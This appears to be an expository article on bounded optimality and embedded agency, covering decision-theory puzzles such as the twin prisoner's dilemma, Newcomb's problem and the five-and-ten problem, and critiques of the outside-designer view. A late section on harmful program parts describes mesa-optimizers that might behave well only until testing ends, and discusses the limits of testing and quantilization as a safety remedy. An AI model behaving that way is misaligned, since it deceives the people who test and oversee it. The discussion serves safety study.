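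A high value in a single environment also does not show that a program is intelligent. If no gliders ever arrive, the block alone scores 1. Under the 1995 definition, too, a trivial program can be bounded-optimal for a trivial task. A measure of intelligence can avoid this by averaging over a wide range of environments, and Orseau and Ring's ρ can be such an average.

Later work obtained stronger results by adding assumptions. Fallenstein and Soares brought back actions and observations, and considered an agent that makes one observation, o, and then chooses one action, a. The action also determines the policy π′ that the agent will use at the next step. They represent a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment by a special outcome, ∗, with probability P′(∗). The expected utility of the action is:

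EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′_∗ + the sum, over every next observation o′, of P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′))

Here EU′_∗ is the expected utility if the boundary breaks down, and EU′(o′, π′(o′)) is the expected utility if it holds and the agent observes o′. If a breakdown has probability 0.1 and expected utility 0.2, and the agent otherwise expects 0.8, the action's expected utility is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. Fallenstein and Soares use this equation to show when an agent can justify a minor rewrite, provided it can trust its successor's proofs. This condition raises the Löbian obstacle. The theorem represents all the effects of heat, tampering and damage with a single number, EU′_∗, so it does not explain what happens in a breakdown.

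Lewandowski and colleagues instead assume that every part of the world follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. They prove that the capacity of an automaton in such a world is limited by the size of its internal state, so there are behaviours it cannot produce. They also study a goal they call interactivity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent scores low if it always does the same thing, because its behaviour is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity an agent can reach, both of which depend on its capacity. From the bounds, a designer can learn something about how useful extra memory is, but only for this goal.

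Another approach is to specify ρ. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) uses a prior that gives more weight to histories that short programs can generate. It interprets each π_t as a "mind-state", a snapshot of a brain detailed enough to determine its strategy and how much pleasure or suffering it contains. With a particular choice of discounting and several approximations, the value of being in state a becomes a weighted sum of the utilities of all mind-states. The weight of a state b is roughly 2^(−K(b|a)), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that turns a into b, so a state that takes ten more bits to reach has about a thousandth of the weight. The formula describes how much one mind should care about another, but it doesn't determine which program a designer should install.

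*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes requirements for a Bayesian theory of embedded agents, but leaves out the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. Orseau and Ring built their model to include this possibility.

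## Worlds that contain copies or predictions of the program

A world that can store and run a program can also run it in two places at once. A company may install the same program on a thousand mail sorters. A rival may simulate one of the sorters or read its source code to predict what it will do. Copies need not be exact. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents can resemble each other because they have a common origin, like AI systems built on the same base model, or because they separately found the same solution to similar tasks.

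The 1995 definition does not allow for copies of the program. The rules f_e and f_p do not depend on the program l, so the environments stay the same while the designer compares programs. But a copy has to change whenever the program does. Space-time embedding allows for this because the environment can read the program, which lets it copy the program as well as punish a single agent.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

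In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the twin version, the two players run the same program.

Suppose a designer has two candidate programs, one that cooperates and one that defects. The other player belongs to the environment, and the designer can describe it in different ways:

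| Program | Twin always cooperates | Twin always defects | Twin runs the chosen program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting is best if the designer writes the twin's program into the environment as a constant, whatever that program is, but cooperating is best if the twin runs whatever program the designer chooses. The definition takes the environment as given, so it can't be used to decide which description is right. Requiring the two programs to be identical doesn't decide it either, because a designer who treats the twin as a constant defector will choose to defect, and the programs will then be identical.

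The designer may also be unsure. Let q be the probability that the other player runs the chosen program, and suppose that otherwise it runs a fixed program that cooperates with probability c. Cooperating then has the higher value if:

2q > (1 − q)(1 + c)

q has to be more than 1/3 if the fixed program always defects, and more than 1/2 if it always cooperates, because defecting gains more against a program that cooperates.

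### Copies made later and predictions made earlier

The order of events often shows which description is right. If someone copies the program to a second machine after the designer has chosen it, that choice causes the behavior of both machines. The designer should therefore let both programs vary together and choose a program that cooperates. This requires an environment that depends on l, but no unusual theory of choice, because the designer is counting all the effects of the decision.

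The same reasoning applies to many predictors. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the agent is a program, and the predictor simulates it after the designer has installed it. A program that takes only the closed box earns $1,000,000, and one that takes both earns $1,000, so the designer should install the first. When that program later runs, the money is already in the closed box and taking both would yield $1,000 more, but a program that takes both would have found the closed box empty.

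If the predictor instead studies the designer, and decides whether to fill the closed box before the designer writes any code, the designer faces the same puzzle as the agent in the original problem. Whatever the closed box contains, a program that takes both boxes will earn $1,000 more than one that takes only the closed box. Yet designers who install programs that take both nearly always find the closed box empty. A similar puzzle arises when two designers with the same training and the same notes each choose a program for one side of a prisoner's dilemma.

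Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice brings about, whereas evidential decision theory also considers what the choice indicates about the world. Applied to programs, they give different formulas:

Causal value: the sum, over every E, of p(E) × U(the history that l produces in E)

Evidential value: the sum, over every E, of p(E | l) × U(the history that l produces in E)

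Here p(E | l) is the probability of the environment given that the designer chooses l. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential value is $990,000 for the program that takes one box and $11,000 for the program that takes both. On the causal formula, the program that takes both is always worth $1,000 more.

Russell and Subramanian use the same distribution p(E) for every program, so a literal reading of their definition favours the causal answer. This is a weak reason to accept that answer, because they were writing about mail sorters and chess computers, where a designer's choice of program is not evidence about which letters or opponents the program will face.

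### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Trouble can arise even without a second player. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only money matters. A designer can easily choose between programs, because one that takes the ten scores 10 and one that takes the five scores 5.

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that knows its own source code and the universe's, and tries to work out the answer by proof. The universe pays out whatever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

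If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y.

If the agent finds a proof that x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it will find such a proof and take the five.

Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
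2. The universe will then pay 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent will not take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, since it follows from the two source codes.
5. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P. So P has a proof.
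6. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Step 3 looks like a trick. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post whose writer doubts the argument, lists the step near the beginning: if the agent takes the five, then taking the ten implies getting 0. This is logically correct whatever the ten-dollar bill is worth. The agent rejects the ten because of a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof.

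They admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the ten by default and the five in response to a proof. An agent that looks for any proof about both bills, shortest first, would take the ten here, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. In a more complicated universe that provably pays the same amounts, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

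Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will not take the ten gives that action a probability of 0, so the expected payoff given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the expected payoff is defined but may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case going right would probably end badly.

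The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but it can mislead an agent whose code others can read. Suppose a program applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can see its source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a rare random theft, so the program might learn that stealing pays, even though a program that stole as a rule would not get the job.

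Bounded optimality ranks all these agents by what they earn, so it puts the proof searcher that takes five dollars below a one-line program that takes ten. Demski and Garrabrant note, however, that comparing programs already separates the agent from the rest of the universe. Bounded optimality also doesn't explain how an agent should reason about the bill it will not take. If someone swapped the two bills in the proof searcher's code, it would take the ten dollars for an equally bad reason and rank level with the one-line program.

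Löb's theorem can also lead programs to a good result. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of it for systems with limited memory and speed, and uses it to study bounded agents that write proofs about each other. One such agent is a program that reads its opponent's code and spends a limited time looking for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two of these programs meet, a proof that both will cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. With enough time to search, they find it, and each gets 3. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so the proof-searching program defects and gets 1.

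A simpler program could cooperate only with opponents whose code is identical to its own. It would also score 3 against an exact copy, but it would defect against a copy with one extra comment. The proof-based program does not depend on such details. A designer could find either program by comparing scores, but only in an environment where the opponent can read the program the designer chose.

### Updateless decision theory

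Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which an agent does better by ignoring something it has just learned. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, under a scoring rule that rewards him for stating what he believes. Alice loses p² dollars.

If Alice sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob is left with a probability of 1/2. So it seems that she should show it. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses a whole dollar whenever she gets one. The table gives her average loss for three possible programs:

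| What Alice's program does | Bob always says 1/2 if the card is hidden | Bob knows the program |
|---|---|---|
| Shows every card | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Shows only low cards | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Hides every card | $0.25 | $0.25 |

A designer who treats Bob's behavior as a fixed part of the environment will pick the program that shows only low cards. If Bob can work out what the program does, the best program hides every card. This is the twin problem again, although Bob is not a copy of Alice and has different goals.

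Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also recommends hiding every card, because an agent following it does whatever its earlier self would have committed to before learning anything. Program choice is much the same, because the designer evaluates the program's responses to both cards before anyone deals one. Under both approaches, Alice will sometimes lose 25 cents that she could have saved by showing her card.

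They also agree about predictors that announce their predictions. Suppose a predictor can demand money from an agent but must first tell the agent, accurately, whether it will pay. The agent's program determines which announcements would be accurate, and the predictor chooses among those. If the program does whatever the predictor announces, either announcement would be accurate, so the predictor announces that the agent will pay. If the program refuses regardless of the announcement, the predictor can accurately announce only a refusal.

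The main difference is who chooses. Updateless decision theory is advice to an agent, which has to work out what its earlier self would have wanted. A bounded-optimal program need not reason about its earlier self. It could hide every card because its code contains no instruction to show one. Bounded optimality also accounts for computing time, which the advice to follow the best earlier commitment does not do by itself.

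Demski and Garrabrant object that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas an embedded agent must be able to think of new possibilities. A program can do this under the 1995 definition, since it may form hypotheses its designer never considered. But the designer still scores it on a fixed list of environments. If none of them contains someone like Bob, the scores give the designer no reason to prefer a program that can keep a secret.

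### Neyman's theorem

Programs can also cooperate when each designer treats the other player as a constant. If two players with unlimited computing power play the prisoner's dilemma for exactly 100 rounds, they will both defect every time. Neither has a reason to cooperate in round 100, since nothing comes after it. Both know they will defect in round 100 whatever happens earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and so on back to the first round.

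Now suppose each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Its state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. A two-state automaton can cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect forever. Two of these automata cooperate throughout and earn 300 each.

A player could earn 302 against this automaton by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last one, but this needs 100 states. While the opponent keeps cooperating, an automaton that returns to an earlier state repeats the same moves forever, so it can first defect in round 100 only if it was in a different state in every round. An automaton with 99 states therefore has to defect by round 99 or not at all. Defecting in round 99 earns 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, the same as always cooperating, and defecting earlier earns less. If neither player can have more than 99 states,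 neither can gain by switching to another automaton.

Neyman's 1985 theorem goes much further. Russell and Subramanian report that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each automaton's number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The automata may therefore have more than enough states to count to the last round. They call this "essentially a bounded optimality result", with memory limited instead of speed, and attribute it to the change from choosing actions to choosing programs.

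In the example with 99 states, each automaton is bounded-optimal in an environment that contains the other. Each cooperates because it cannot count far enough to exploit its opponent, and the opponent would punish any earlier attempt. The two automata don't need to be identical. Two automata that always defect are also bounded-optimal against each other, though they earn only 100 each. The definition requires only that each program be the best available response to the other, so it does not favour the better pair.

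### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, presents a form of evidential decision theory that lets the agent itself take its twin into account. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, not just the environment, and each hypothesis describes what the agent will do as well as what it will perceive. An agent's own action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about other agents that may resemble it.

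Suppose an agent believes it is in a universe where it and its twin either both cooperate or both defect. If it considers cooperating, it rules out mutual defection and expects a payoff of 3, compared with 1 if it considers defecting. It therefore cooperates, without assuming that its action affects its twin.

The agent doesn't have to know from the start that it has a twin. The paper analyses two such agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. The payoffs are 2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 3 and 0 when they differ. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is an identical copy. Otherwise, it assumes the other's policy is an independent draw from a large collection. Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn from this collection would defect for the first k rounds against an opponent that also defects. After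 k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy is:

α / (α + (1 − α) × m_k)

The probability that the other agent is a copy rises over time, because copies always make the same moves, while independent policies match only by coincidence. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates once this probability exceeds 1/2. Suppose the initial probability of a copy, α, is 0.2, and the probability m_k that an independent policy matches for k rounds falls from 1 to 0.55, 0.325 and then 0.2125. The probability of a copy then rises to about 0.54 after three rounds, so both agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. If α is too low, they never cooperate. For instance, if a tenth of the policies in the collection always defect against a defector, α must be greater than 1/11 for the agents to cooperate.

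The result therefore depends on the prior, which an agent cannot choose for itself before it has one. A designer can compare priors in the same way as programs. If m_k keeps falling towards 0.1, the scores over 100 rounds are:

| Initial probability of a copy | Against a copy | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 197 | 99 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 99 |

An agent that expects a copy but meets the defector cooperates once, loses one point, sees that the moves differ and defects from then on. A designer whose program may meet copies of itself would usually accept that risk. The paper also argues more generally for a high α. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple universes favours copies. The paper also proves that Solomonoff's prior,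 which AIXI uses, always links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment when the prior covers universes that include the agent.

These agents avoid the 0/0 problem by giving every action some probability in every situation. As Demski and Garrabrant warned, this does not guarantee sensible expectations. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would show that it is in a terrible universe, so it never departs and never learns that the belief is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, outside simple repeated games, beliefs of this kind can make any set of deterministic policies stable, however bad. An agent that always takes the five-dollar bill could be stable in the same way.

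An agent that separates itself from its environment can also learn to cooperate with its twin, if it starts out believing strongly enough that the environment copies its moves. The paper points out that this belief is false, because the other player chooses independently. But the two kinds of agent can behave the same way, and they would then get the same score under the 1995 definition, so a designer could install either.

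The theory's most general agents cannot run on any real machine. To predict a universe that contains itself, such an agent needs a hypothesis that includes its own reasoning, and AIXI has no such hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this by giving all the agents the same oracle, an uncomputable device that answers questions about programs that consult the oracle. Its answers are consistent, so the agents can predict each other without an endless regress. No program in L_M has such an oracle, and the paper leaves open how much of the benefit remains when a real system can only approximate it.

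## Who chooses the program

Every version of the definition so far relies on a designer who compares candidate programs and installs one, whether the machine is outside the world or inside it. Critics object that program-level optimality merely moves the Cartesian split, because the designer still looks at the world from outside even if the agent is now part of it.

### The objection step by step

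The argument runs as follows:

1. A program can be the best only in comparison with others, so the designer needs a list of candidates, nearly all of which will never run.
2. To compare them fairly, the designer has to imagine each one in the same place in the same world. The world therefore needs an empty place for a program, and everything else must stay fixed while the candidates change.
3. The designer doesn't know which world is real, so the comparison also needs a prior over worlds, each with an empty place in it.
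4. An agent inside the world has none of these things. It is already one particular program, it already fills its place, and it is too small to hold a detailed model of even one world.
5. So the phrase "the best program" has a meaning only for someone who views the world from outside.

The remark about the empty place comes from Demski and Garrabrant. They noticed that the five-and-ten problem, in which a proof-searching agent takes the smaller of two bills, looks easy from outside because if one agent does badly, we can try another. But to do this we must already have divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an empty place for the agent, and they call this division "most of the work". The agent itself can't observe how its winnings depend on its choice, because it will make only one choice.

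A mail sorter's program goes into a memory chip, so the hole seems obvious. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a designer could cut the hole with or without the second machine and get opposite answers. Soares asks more generally which worlds contain a given algorithm. Most computable worlds don't, and he reports that intuitions about what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm have been hard to formalize. Orseau and Ring avoid the question by giving the program its own tape at the start. This is reasonable for a designer who is about to load a known chip, but it doesn't explain how an agent could locate itself in a world.

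Soares also objects to the prior. He grants that Orseau and Ring describe the problem people face when they build an embedded agent. But their definition needs a distribution, ρ, that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so it explains little about how an agent inside the world should form beliefs. The designer shouldn't simply write current science into ρ either. Soares points out that the world once looked Newtonian to scientists, and that an artificial agent might come to know more science than its programmers.

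Orseau and Ring's broad mixture of environments allows for such surprises, but the designer then can't calculate the programs' values. Their definition of the best self-modifying agent uses a distribution of this kind. They note that the definition is uncomputable, although the program that satisfies it is computable.

Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach makes intelligence depend on the choices of a "super-intelligent designer" who looks at the world from outside. They argue that embedded agents can't leave the universe to work out how they should think.

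Demski and Garrabrant object that embedded agents have to solve different kinds of problems from an agent larger than its world. A definition that begins with an outside designer leaves those problems out. Their objection is not that the calculation is impractical. They side with the theorist in an imaginary exchange, where a programmer dismisses the theorist's abstract model because nobody would ever run it. The theorist answers that the model helps people understand something that also matters for programs they would run.

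### Engineers outside their programs

Russell and Subramanian would accept much of this, since they openly leave the designer to choose the program, the utility function and the prior. They don't offer their definition of bounded optimality as advice to the agent.

Real designers also stand outside the programs they write, in the sense the definition requires. An engineer can keep two programs on a disk, load each in turn into the same mail sorter and count the misdirected letters. The engineer is part of the universe but not of either program, and the sorter's memory is a place where either program could go. For ordinary engineering, it is therefore harmless to assume a list of candidate programs and a hole that any of them could fill.

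The designer doesn't always have to be super-intelligent, either. In their mail-sorting simulation, Russell and Subramanian chose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40. They prove that at least one best sequence runs its networks in increasing order of quality, which leaves about 2^40 sequences, or roughly a trillion. Their general algorithm finds a best sequence by filling in a table, and its work is proportional to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. Here n²L is 40² × 820, or about 1.3 million.

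The designer can also start without knowing how good the procedures are. Russell and Subramanian's bound on the value lost through learning, ε + 2ε_q, holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q). The best program contains m procedures, δ is the chance that a learned procedure exceeds its error limit ε, and δ_q is the chance that a quality estimate exceeds its error limit ε_q. If m is 5 and both chances are 1%, the bound holds with probability above 90%. For some languages of decision procedures, the number of training episodes grows only polynomially as the allowed errors shrink.

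These results depend on the narrow assumptions that the candidates are sequences of simple procedures and that each letter is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Russell and Subramanian consider a fixed distribution too restrictive for learning agents, because what an agent learns may affect the episodes it meets later. If an agent will deal with technicians, rivals and its own copies, the designer cannot test each candidate in the same world, because the world cannot be restarted. The designer has to imagine the trials instead, which requires a model of the world.

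### Designers inside the world

Orseau and Ring concede more to the critics. In their framework, an agent's choices result from computations that the environment performs on the agent's bits. Only the processes that define the first program, such as the programmers, exercise "genuine choice". But the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions. Orseau and Ring note that one can then ask which environments would most probably have produced a given agent.

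Treating the programmers as part of the environment leaves the definition unchanged. The environment then determines the starting program, π_1, but the formula for the best program still treats π_1 as something that a chooser can vary freely. To apply the same standard to the programmers, we would have to treat their brains as programs and compare them with other possible brains, and someone else would have to make that comparison.

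The 1995 definition counts the time that the program spends computing but not the time that a bounded designer spends choosing the program. Suppose a sorting office will close in 1,000 days. The designer can install the best single network today, or delay opening to find the best sequence of networks, which performs 7% better. The delay is worthwhile if it lasts less than about 65 days, because 935 days at 1.07 times the performance achieve about as much as 1,000 days with the single network. But the designer learns of the 7% improvement only by searching. Deciding how long to search also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision.

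Russell and Subramanian rejected metalevel rationality because choosing computations is itself a computation. They optimized programs instead, which moved this problem from the agent to the designer, because the agent only has to run its program.

The LessWrong essay *Embedded self justification or something like that*, by nostalgebraist, illustrates such a regress with an agent that spends much of its time on one slow calculation. The agent diverts some resources to research and finds a faster algorithm. It then designs a procedure for deciding when to do such research, and another for improving that procedure. Several levels later, the agent has hardly moved, and a stupid but fast predator eats it.

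The essay divides an agent's methods into an interior and a boundary. The interior contains the methods the agent has tested and selected. The boundary contains the outermost methods, which the agent uses to test others but has never tested against alternatives, because its resources ran out. A business might review its projects and also how it reviews them, but at some level the reviewing stops. Adding another level only moves the boundary outwards. The agent has examined the boundary methods least, although it relies on them to justify everything else.

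One commenter on the essay suggested turning the levels into a loop, with a procedure that can improve itself as well as the level below. This would shorten the regress, but the agent would still have to judge each change by its current, untested methods. Another commenter observed that people stop when further levels seem to require a lot of resources for little improvement. In reply, nostalgebraist agreed that such decisions are probably always pragmatic, but thought this cast doubt on whether a theory could assess agents as strong as ourselves.

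The essay grew out of a worry about outside assessment. Its premise was that if people are powerful enough to assess a proposed artificial general intelligence in some way, the AI must be powerful enough to assess itself in the same way. The designers of such an AI would then gain no special insight from being outside it. By contrast, an engineer can spend a year studying decisions that an ordinary mail sorter has to make in ten seconds. The reply from engineering practice is therefore stronger for simple agents than for agents with as much time and computing power as their designers.

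### Choosing from everything feasible

Another essay by nostalgebraist, *When does rationality as search have nontrivial implications*, criticizes theories that define rationality as following the best of all feasible strategies. Searching for the best one is usually infeasible. Any agent we can build is a single strategy, and whatever makes it good is part of that strategy. If it helps to average over several models or to prefer simple ones, the good strategies already do this, so the theory adds only the benefit of a search that nobody can carry out.

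In nostalgebraist's view, it is therefore misleading to say that good agents approximate the search. A successful chess player doesn't approximately consult every possible player and favour those with the best records. In a comment, nostalgebraist compares such theories to the advice "do the most rational thing, and also, remember to stay hydrated". Most sensible behaviour conforms to this advice, but only because of its first half.

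Bounded optimality is open to this criticism if L_M contains everything that M can run, because M can't search L_M. But the essay allows that a narrower search can have practical implications if the candidates are limited enough that something feasible is not among them. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter meets this condition, since the algorithm that fills in the table is practical and is not a sequence of neural networks. The example also yields advice that engineers can use, such as running the networks in increasing order of quality. A commenter gives another practical example, neural architecture search, which looks for good network designs but evaluates only a small subset of the possible designs.

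### True models and useful models

Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four problems, and the dispute matters for two of them. One is embedded world-models, or how an agent can model a world too large to fit inside it.

Theorems about Bayesian reasoners often assume realizability, meaning that the reasoner's prior gives the true world nonzero probability. Even without this assumption, the reasoner never predicts much worse than any hypothesis it considers. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the reasoner's extra loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024.

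Other guarantees fail. Suppose a reasoner watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and gives them equal weight at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the reasoner is about 98% sure of the 60% hypothesis. The lead will eventually reverse, and the reasoner will become just as sure of the other hypothesis. It never settles on either one, and while it expects 60% heads, it gets about 50%. Demski and Garrabrant list both faults, endless oscillation and poorly calibrated probabilities, among the possible problems of lacking realizability.

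A bounded-optimal program does not need a true model. A mail sorter can do well by reasoning about letters and bins without any theory of atoms. Soares describes an agent that considers only worlds that can be written as programs under a certain length and that take at most t steps of computation per turn. Considering them all takes the agent more than t steps, so any world that contains the agent also takes more than t steps. The agent therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. If it still sorts letters better than any other program its machine can run, it is bounded-optimal.

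The designer's prior has to meet a stricter requirement. Take two procedures from Russell and Subramanian's deadline example: r2 needs 5 seconds and yields actions worth 0.5, while r3 needs 7 seconds and yields actions worth 0.7. Suppose now that the deadline is the same for every letter, and that the designer thinks it might be either 6 or 8 seconds. If the sorter can remember what happened to earlier letters, the scores for 100 letters are:

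| Program | Deadline of 8 seconds | Deadline of 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Always r2 | 50 | 50 |
| Always r3 | 70 | 0 |
| r3 until it first misses a deadline, then r2 | 70 | 49.5 |

Suppose the real deadline is 6 seconds, but the designer's prior gives this no weight. The program that always runs r3 then ties with the one that can switch, and even a slight penalty for memory would put the r3 program ahead. The designer would then install it, and it would earn nothing. If the prior gives 6 seconds any positive weight and there is no penalty for memory, the program that can switch scores higher. If none of the candidates can learn, the designer will prefer r3 to r2 unless the weight on 6 seconds is more than 2/7.

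Under bounded optimality, then, the designer, rather than the program, has to satisfy realizability. The designer's prior needs to contain a world where the programs would score nearly as they would in the real one, but that world doesn't have to be described in full detail. For a mail sorter, two possible deadlines might be enough. When an agent has wider influence, it is harder to know what the designer can safely leave out. An embedded designer can't solve this by considering every world he or she could simulate in full, because that would exclude every world that contains the designer, just as Soares's agent excludes every world that contains the agent.

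Having the true world in the prior may not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world could know the true physics and starting conditions but work out the consequences only very roughly. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few sentences, but a designer who knows them, and so has the right prior, can still only guess which of the 2^400 patterns in a 20-by-20 square will protect its heart longest.

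### Harmful parts of a program

The other problem is subsystem alignment, or how to keep the parts of an agent from working against each other. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that builds houses creates a part that cares only about building stairs.

Such parts can't lower the optimum. Programs that contain them are just more entries in L_M, and adding entries to a list never lowers its highest score. If a part does more harm than good, and M can run the same program without it, then the program that contains it is not the best one. (Here "harm" means harm according to the designer's utility function and prior.)

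This guarantee covers only the best program, and designers usually have to settle for what an imperfect search finds. Demski and Garrabrant argued in 2019 that a powerful search through a rich enough space might find a program that itself performs a search. They call the original search the base optimizer and the program it finds a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's goal has to serve the designer's goal in the cases that the search checks, since the search would otherwise have rejected it, but it may not do so in other cases. They offer evolution as a precedent, since it selected organisms for reproduction, and some of those organisms now understand evolution and want other things. A mesa-optimizer that knew about the base optimizer might behave well only until the testing was over.

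Testing is a weak defence against this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some faulty programs print 1 for a very long time before they print a 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function, so a tester cannot compute a safe waiting time from a program's length. This result assumes unlimited memory. A computer with only eight megabytes and no input has at most 2^(2^26) states, so it must start repeating itself within that many steps. A tester could wait that long in principle, but not in practice.

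A search that estimates scores imperfectly also tends to pick programs whose estimates are too high. Suppose 1,000 programs are all worth exactly 0.5, and the designer's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.82. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when people optimize for it. Russell and Subramanian's learning bound allows for such errors with the term 2ε_q, but only because they can bound the error for all the relevant procedures at once. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can account for the faults of proposals heavily optimized to look good under that same prior.

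One remedy Demski and Garrabrant discuss is quantilization, in which the designer picks a program at random from the best-scoring fraction, f, of a starting distribution, instead of the highest-scoring one. Suppose the average error in the starting distribution is at most c. In the worst case, all the overestimation is in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.001 and f is 0.01, this is 0.1. The method is only as reliable as the starting distribution, and they ask where a designer would get one that can be trusted.

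### Principles for agents inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for agents that are part of the world, with foundations as strong as those Bayesian reasoning provides for dualistic agents. It should explain how an agent can reason well from its own position, for example when it considers actions it won't take or holds beliefs whose consequences it can't work out. They admit that there may be no objectively correct answer to what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. But intelligent agents do make decisions in the real world, and Demski and Garrabrant want to know how, which identifying the best program from outside doesn't explain.

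According to nostalgebraist, it is unreasonable to want "a theory like this, except for embedded agents", because a theory that guides such agents would have to work within the same limits as they do. Agents constantly use quick rules of thumb, and if each use needed a slow argument to justify it, the arguments would fall further and further behind. In the comments on *Embedded self justification or something like that*, nostalgebraist expects a helpful theory to produce rules that are fast enough to use, and considers an impractically slow version that still works to be a contradiction in terms. Demski and Garrabrant, however, would welcome a theory that nobody could run if it helped them understand agents that people can build.

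A commenter on the same essay proposes an agent with a fixed core that learns to use a larger computer around it well. The core is the agent's boundary because it can't change. A theorem justifies the design by limiting the agent's regret, meaning how much worse it does than it could have done. The theorem relies on a prior over incomplete models, each describing a pattern in the world small enough to fit in the agent's memory. People would still have to choose that prior and prove the theorem before switching the agent on, but none of the models would have to describe the whole world.

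## Theories that keep an agent but place it inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent, Emmy, is part of her world and has limited computing power, but these are separate properties. The 1995 definition of bounded optimality limits an agent's computing power but does not let the environment directly change its memory. Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that some problems of embedded agents do not come from limits on computation. For example, the environment may be able to corrupt an agent's code through a side channel, however fast the agent can think.

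An embedded agent with unlimited computing power may not make sense, since an agent inside a computationally limited universe must itself be limited. Wyeth admits that studying such agents risks producing a "theory of nothing". One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the answer may depend on how fast the agent's power grows compared with its environment's. Wyeth still prefers to study embedding separately from computational limits, because solving both problems at once is so hard. A complete solution would have to be something like the best program for a given physical machine, which bounded optimality defines but doesn't provide.

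Three variants of AIXI treat the agent as part of the world in some respect but leave its computing power unlimited. Reflective AIXI can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy, and joint AIXI predicts its own actions and percepts together. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski et al.) instead describes agents that are limited because their environment simulates them.

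| Theory | Limit on computation | How the agent is part of its world |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | It is not |
| Bounded optimality (1995) | The machine, M | It is not |
| Reflective AIXI | None | The world can contain equally powerful agents |
| Self-AIXI | None | The agent has to learn what it will do |
| Joint AIXI | None | One hypothesis explains both actions and percepts |
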